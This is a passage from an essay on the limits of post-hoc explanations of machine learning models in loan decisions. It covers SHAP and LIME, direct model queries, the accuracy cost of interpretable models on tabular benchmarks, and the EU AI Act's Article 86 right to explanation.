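That makes the definition of "informative" stricter than the word's ordinary meaning. A reader who applies an anchor with a precision of 0.95 to random people who meet its rule will predict the model's decision correctly 95% of the time. The anchor still counts as uninformative because a deep enough tree could fit its exceptions around any finite sample. Günther and colleagues go too far when they say that without further assurances "one cannot deduce any tangible information" from current explanations. Accuracy of 95% on new cases is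 tangible information, and so is what an applicant learns about one other input from a counterfactual.

Their defence is that a method must be judged on how its explanations for different inputs fit together, and that explainers probe the model at other inputs anyway. This is a fair standard for an auditor who wants to learn how a model behaves in general, but an applicant may need only one true statement about their own case.

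*On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) shows that a decision has no sufficient explanation if the explanation must be a selection of parts of the input and the whole input could be part of another input with a different label. Suppose a loan application lists only the things a person has. An applicant who lists only an income is refused, but one who lists an income and savings is approved. No selection from the first list can guarantee refusal, because the second list contains everything on the first. A weaker requirement is that the model gives the same answer when it receives only the selected parts. Some selection always meets this requirement, but the loan rule also refuses an empty application, so an empty explanation meets it for every refusal.

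### From possible models to trained ones

Both sets of proofs cover every model in a class, but a lender has one trained model, which may be far simpler than its class allows. A real credit score is unlikely to be tent-shaped. If the lender guarantees that its score never falls as income rises, we know without calculating an attribution that a pay rise can't lower the score.

We need evidence that a model is simple, though, and high accuracy doesn't provide it. One kind of evidence is a proven limit on how fast the model's output and its slope can change. Günther and colleagues note that researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so such limits don't have to make a model inaccurate. Another kind of evidence is a test of whether attributions predict what a trained model does.

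Bilodeau and colleagues ran this test on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then used the attributions to predict whether raising the feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

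The first of these tests puts SHAP at a disadvantage because it treats a high SHAP value as a sign that raising the feature helps. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. If income has a positive weight, anyone with a below-average income gets a negative SHAP value for it, although a pay rise would help them. SHAP's sign would therefore be right only about half the time, even on a linear model. Integrated gradients did better when its reference was each feature's minimum than when it was the average, which is consistent with this explanation because no value lies below the minimum. The experiment is good evidence against a common way of reading SHAP values, but weaker evidence that the trained networks were complicated.

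In a small theoretical result, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for models of the form axⁿ − x with a random a, the sign of a complete and linear attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time, if the reference values average zero and the average of their nth powers is between 1/2 and 1. So the failures don't require unusual models, but again they occur only when someone reads the sign as a direction.

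### Querying the model directly

We can often answer a specific question by querying the model directly, without an attribution. One query at £55,000 distinguishes the two tent models, because the first returns 0.55 and the second returns 0.45.

Questions about many features at once require more queries. Suppose we want to know whether raising any combination of ten features by up to 5% can raise the output by 1%, and we know that the output never changes faster than the inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 random queries would detect such an effect with more than 90% probability. That number seems too low if the effect occurs only in one corner of the range, where few random points land. A regular grid with three values per feature would detect it with certainty, using 3¹⁰ = 59,049 queries, but the same method would need 3.5 billion queries for 20 features. Bilodeau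 and colleagues proved that this kind of exponential growth is unavoidable without further knowledge of the model.

Queries may fail to find a simple explanation even when one exists. *The Query Channel* (2026) treats masking methods such as LIME and Kernel SHAP as a noisy communication line. If the explanation requires more information than the masked queries can carry, no way of processing the answers will recover it reliably. This favours narrow questions because they need fewer bits.

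### The case for models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that important decisions should use models that people can understand without a separate explanation. One of her arguments, quoted in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), is that post-hoc explanations must be wrong, since a completely faithful one would equal the original model. But an incomplete explanation isn't necessarily wrong. For example, "With savings, you would have been approved" can correctly describe what a loan model would do, even though it leaves out most of the model's rule.

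A better argument for the same conclusion is that the lender chose to use a black box and could have looked for an equally accurate model that people can read. For the loan rule, a scorecard could give two points for an income and one each for savings and a guarantor, with approval at three points. This reproduces all eight decisions. The applicant can check the effect of any change by adding up points, without trusting anyone's choice of reference distribution or kernel width.

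One reason to expect a readable model to exist for real data is the Rashomon effect, which tends to be large when data are noisy. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that if there are many good complex models, and simple functions can approximate complex ones closely, then some of the good models should be close to simple models that are nearly as good. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which researchers can prove this before they search for a simple model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats a rule of thumb that a simple accurate model is more likely to exist if very different algorithms reach similar accuracy on a dataset. A complex model's good score is not evidence that it needed the complexity, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people never try to build a readable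 one.

The proofs about informativeness strengthen the case for using readable models. They show that a model's explanations reveal little about its decisions for other people unless the model is simple. If it is that simple, a readable model might have been enough. But "simple" in the proofs means something like low curvature, and an image network can have low curvature and still be unreadable.

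Critics also use the Rashomon effect against readable models. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) points out that Breiman, the statistician who named the effect, meant it as a warning against drawing conclusions from simple models that fit well, since other models can fit equally well and support different conclusions. But it adds that the problem is worse for complex models. The warning also matters more to a scientist than to an applicant.

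*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that local explanations can be useful if researchers state their limits and test them, much as we rely on human experts who explain their judgements after the fact. The comparison is reasonable, but it depends on testing, and tests of explanations often disagree. A simpler defence of local explanations is that many people, such as applicants and customers with API access, have to deal with a black box that someone else chose.

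### How much accuracy does a readable model cost?

Rudin's claim that interpretable models usually lose little accuracy concerns tables with meaningful features, not photographs or text. Much of the recent evidence comes from the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns a separate curve for each feature, sometimes adds terms for a few pairs of features, and sums the results. A reader can see the whole income curve, so a tent-shaped bump in it would be obvious.

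*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found that the EBM scored 0.8430, almost the same as CatBoost, a boosted tree model (0.8439), and TabICL, a large network pretrained for tabular data (0.8440). The EBM also scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL needed 19 minutes on a graphics processor. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the EBM had the best average rank across 40 datasets, 16 of them synthetic, just ahead of two boosted tree models. More compact readable models trailed by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points of AUC.

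Other comparisons are less favourable. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that logistic regression's F1 score was about half that of the boosted trees, or less, on three of seven datasets. Single decision trees came closer but still lost on all seven. On the benchmark *TabArena* (2025), which gives models Elo ratings, the best EBM was rated 1,292 and the best black box 1,569. By the formula in *TabPFN-3* (2026), under which a 400-point gap means a 91% win rate, the black box should win on about 83% of datasets. Wins can be narrow, though. On average, the best method for each dataset had an error 14.4% lower than the EBM's and 8.3% lower than that of LightGBM, a boosted tree model.

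The gap between readable models and the best black boxes may have widened since. In its November 2026 ratings, *TabAbax* (2026) gives the pretrained model Kumo-Tabular 1,957 points and the best version of CatBoost 1,169, which implies that Kumo-Tabular beats CatBoost about 99% of the time. A readable model that matches boosted trees may therefore no longer match the best black box.

These averages can't settle the question for a particular lender, whose data may resemble the heart study or the benchmark. But they support training a readable model first and measuring how much the black box improves on it. A difference of 0.001 hardly seems to justify the loss of clarity. Readable models also have drawbacks. An EBM with 100 features has at least 100 curves, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, found that those designed to keep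 models sparse took significantly longer to train.

### Article 86

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions. Günther and colleagues "find it hard to imagine" that current local post-hoc methods are appropriate under the Act. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, had already argued against using such methods to meet legal duties to explain. They were concerned that a lender with a conflict of interest could choose among many methods and settings to get the explanation that suits it, but the newer proofs apply to honest lenders too.

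The proofs don't settle the legal question, because Article 86 requires the main elements of a decision, and an explanation can give a true one without revealing how the model treats other people. But they do suggest that a lender could also guarantee that its score never falls as income rises, or that the stated reasons would be the same for anyone whose income is within £2,000 of the applicant's.

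Someone would have to check such guarantees. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied auditors who can only query a model's decisions and explanations, and proved bounds on how many queries they need to find contradictions by pooling the answers. A regulator with access to the model could verify the guarantee directly, at least for models small enough for current verification software.
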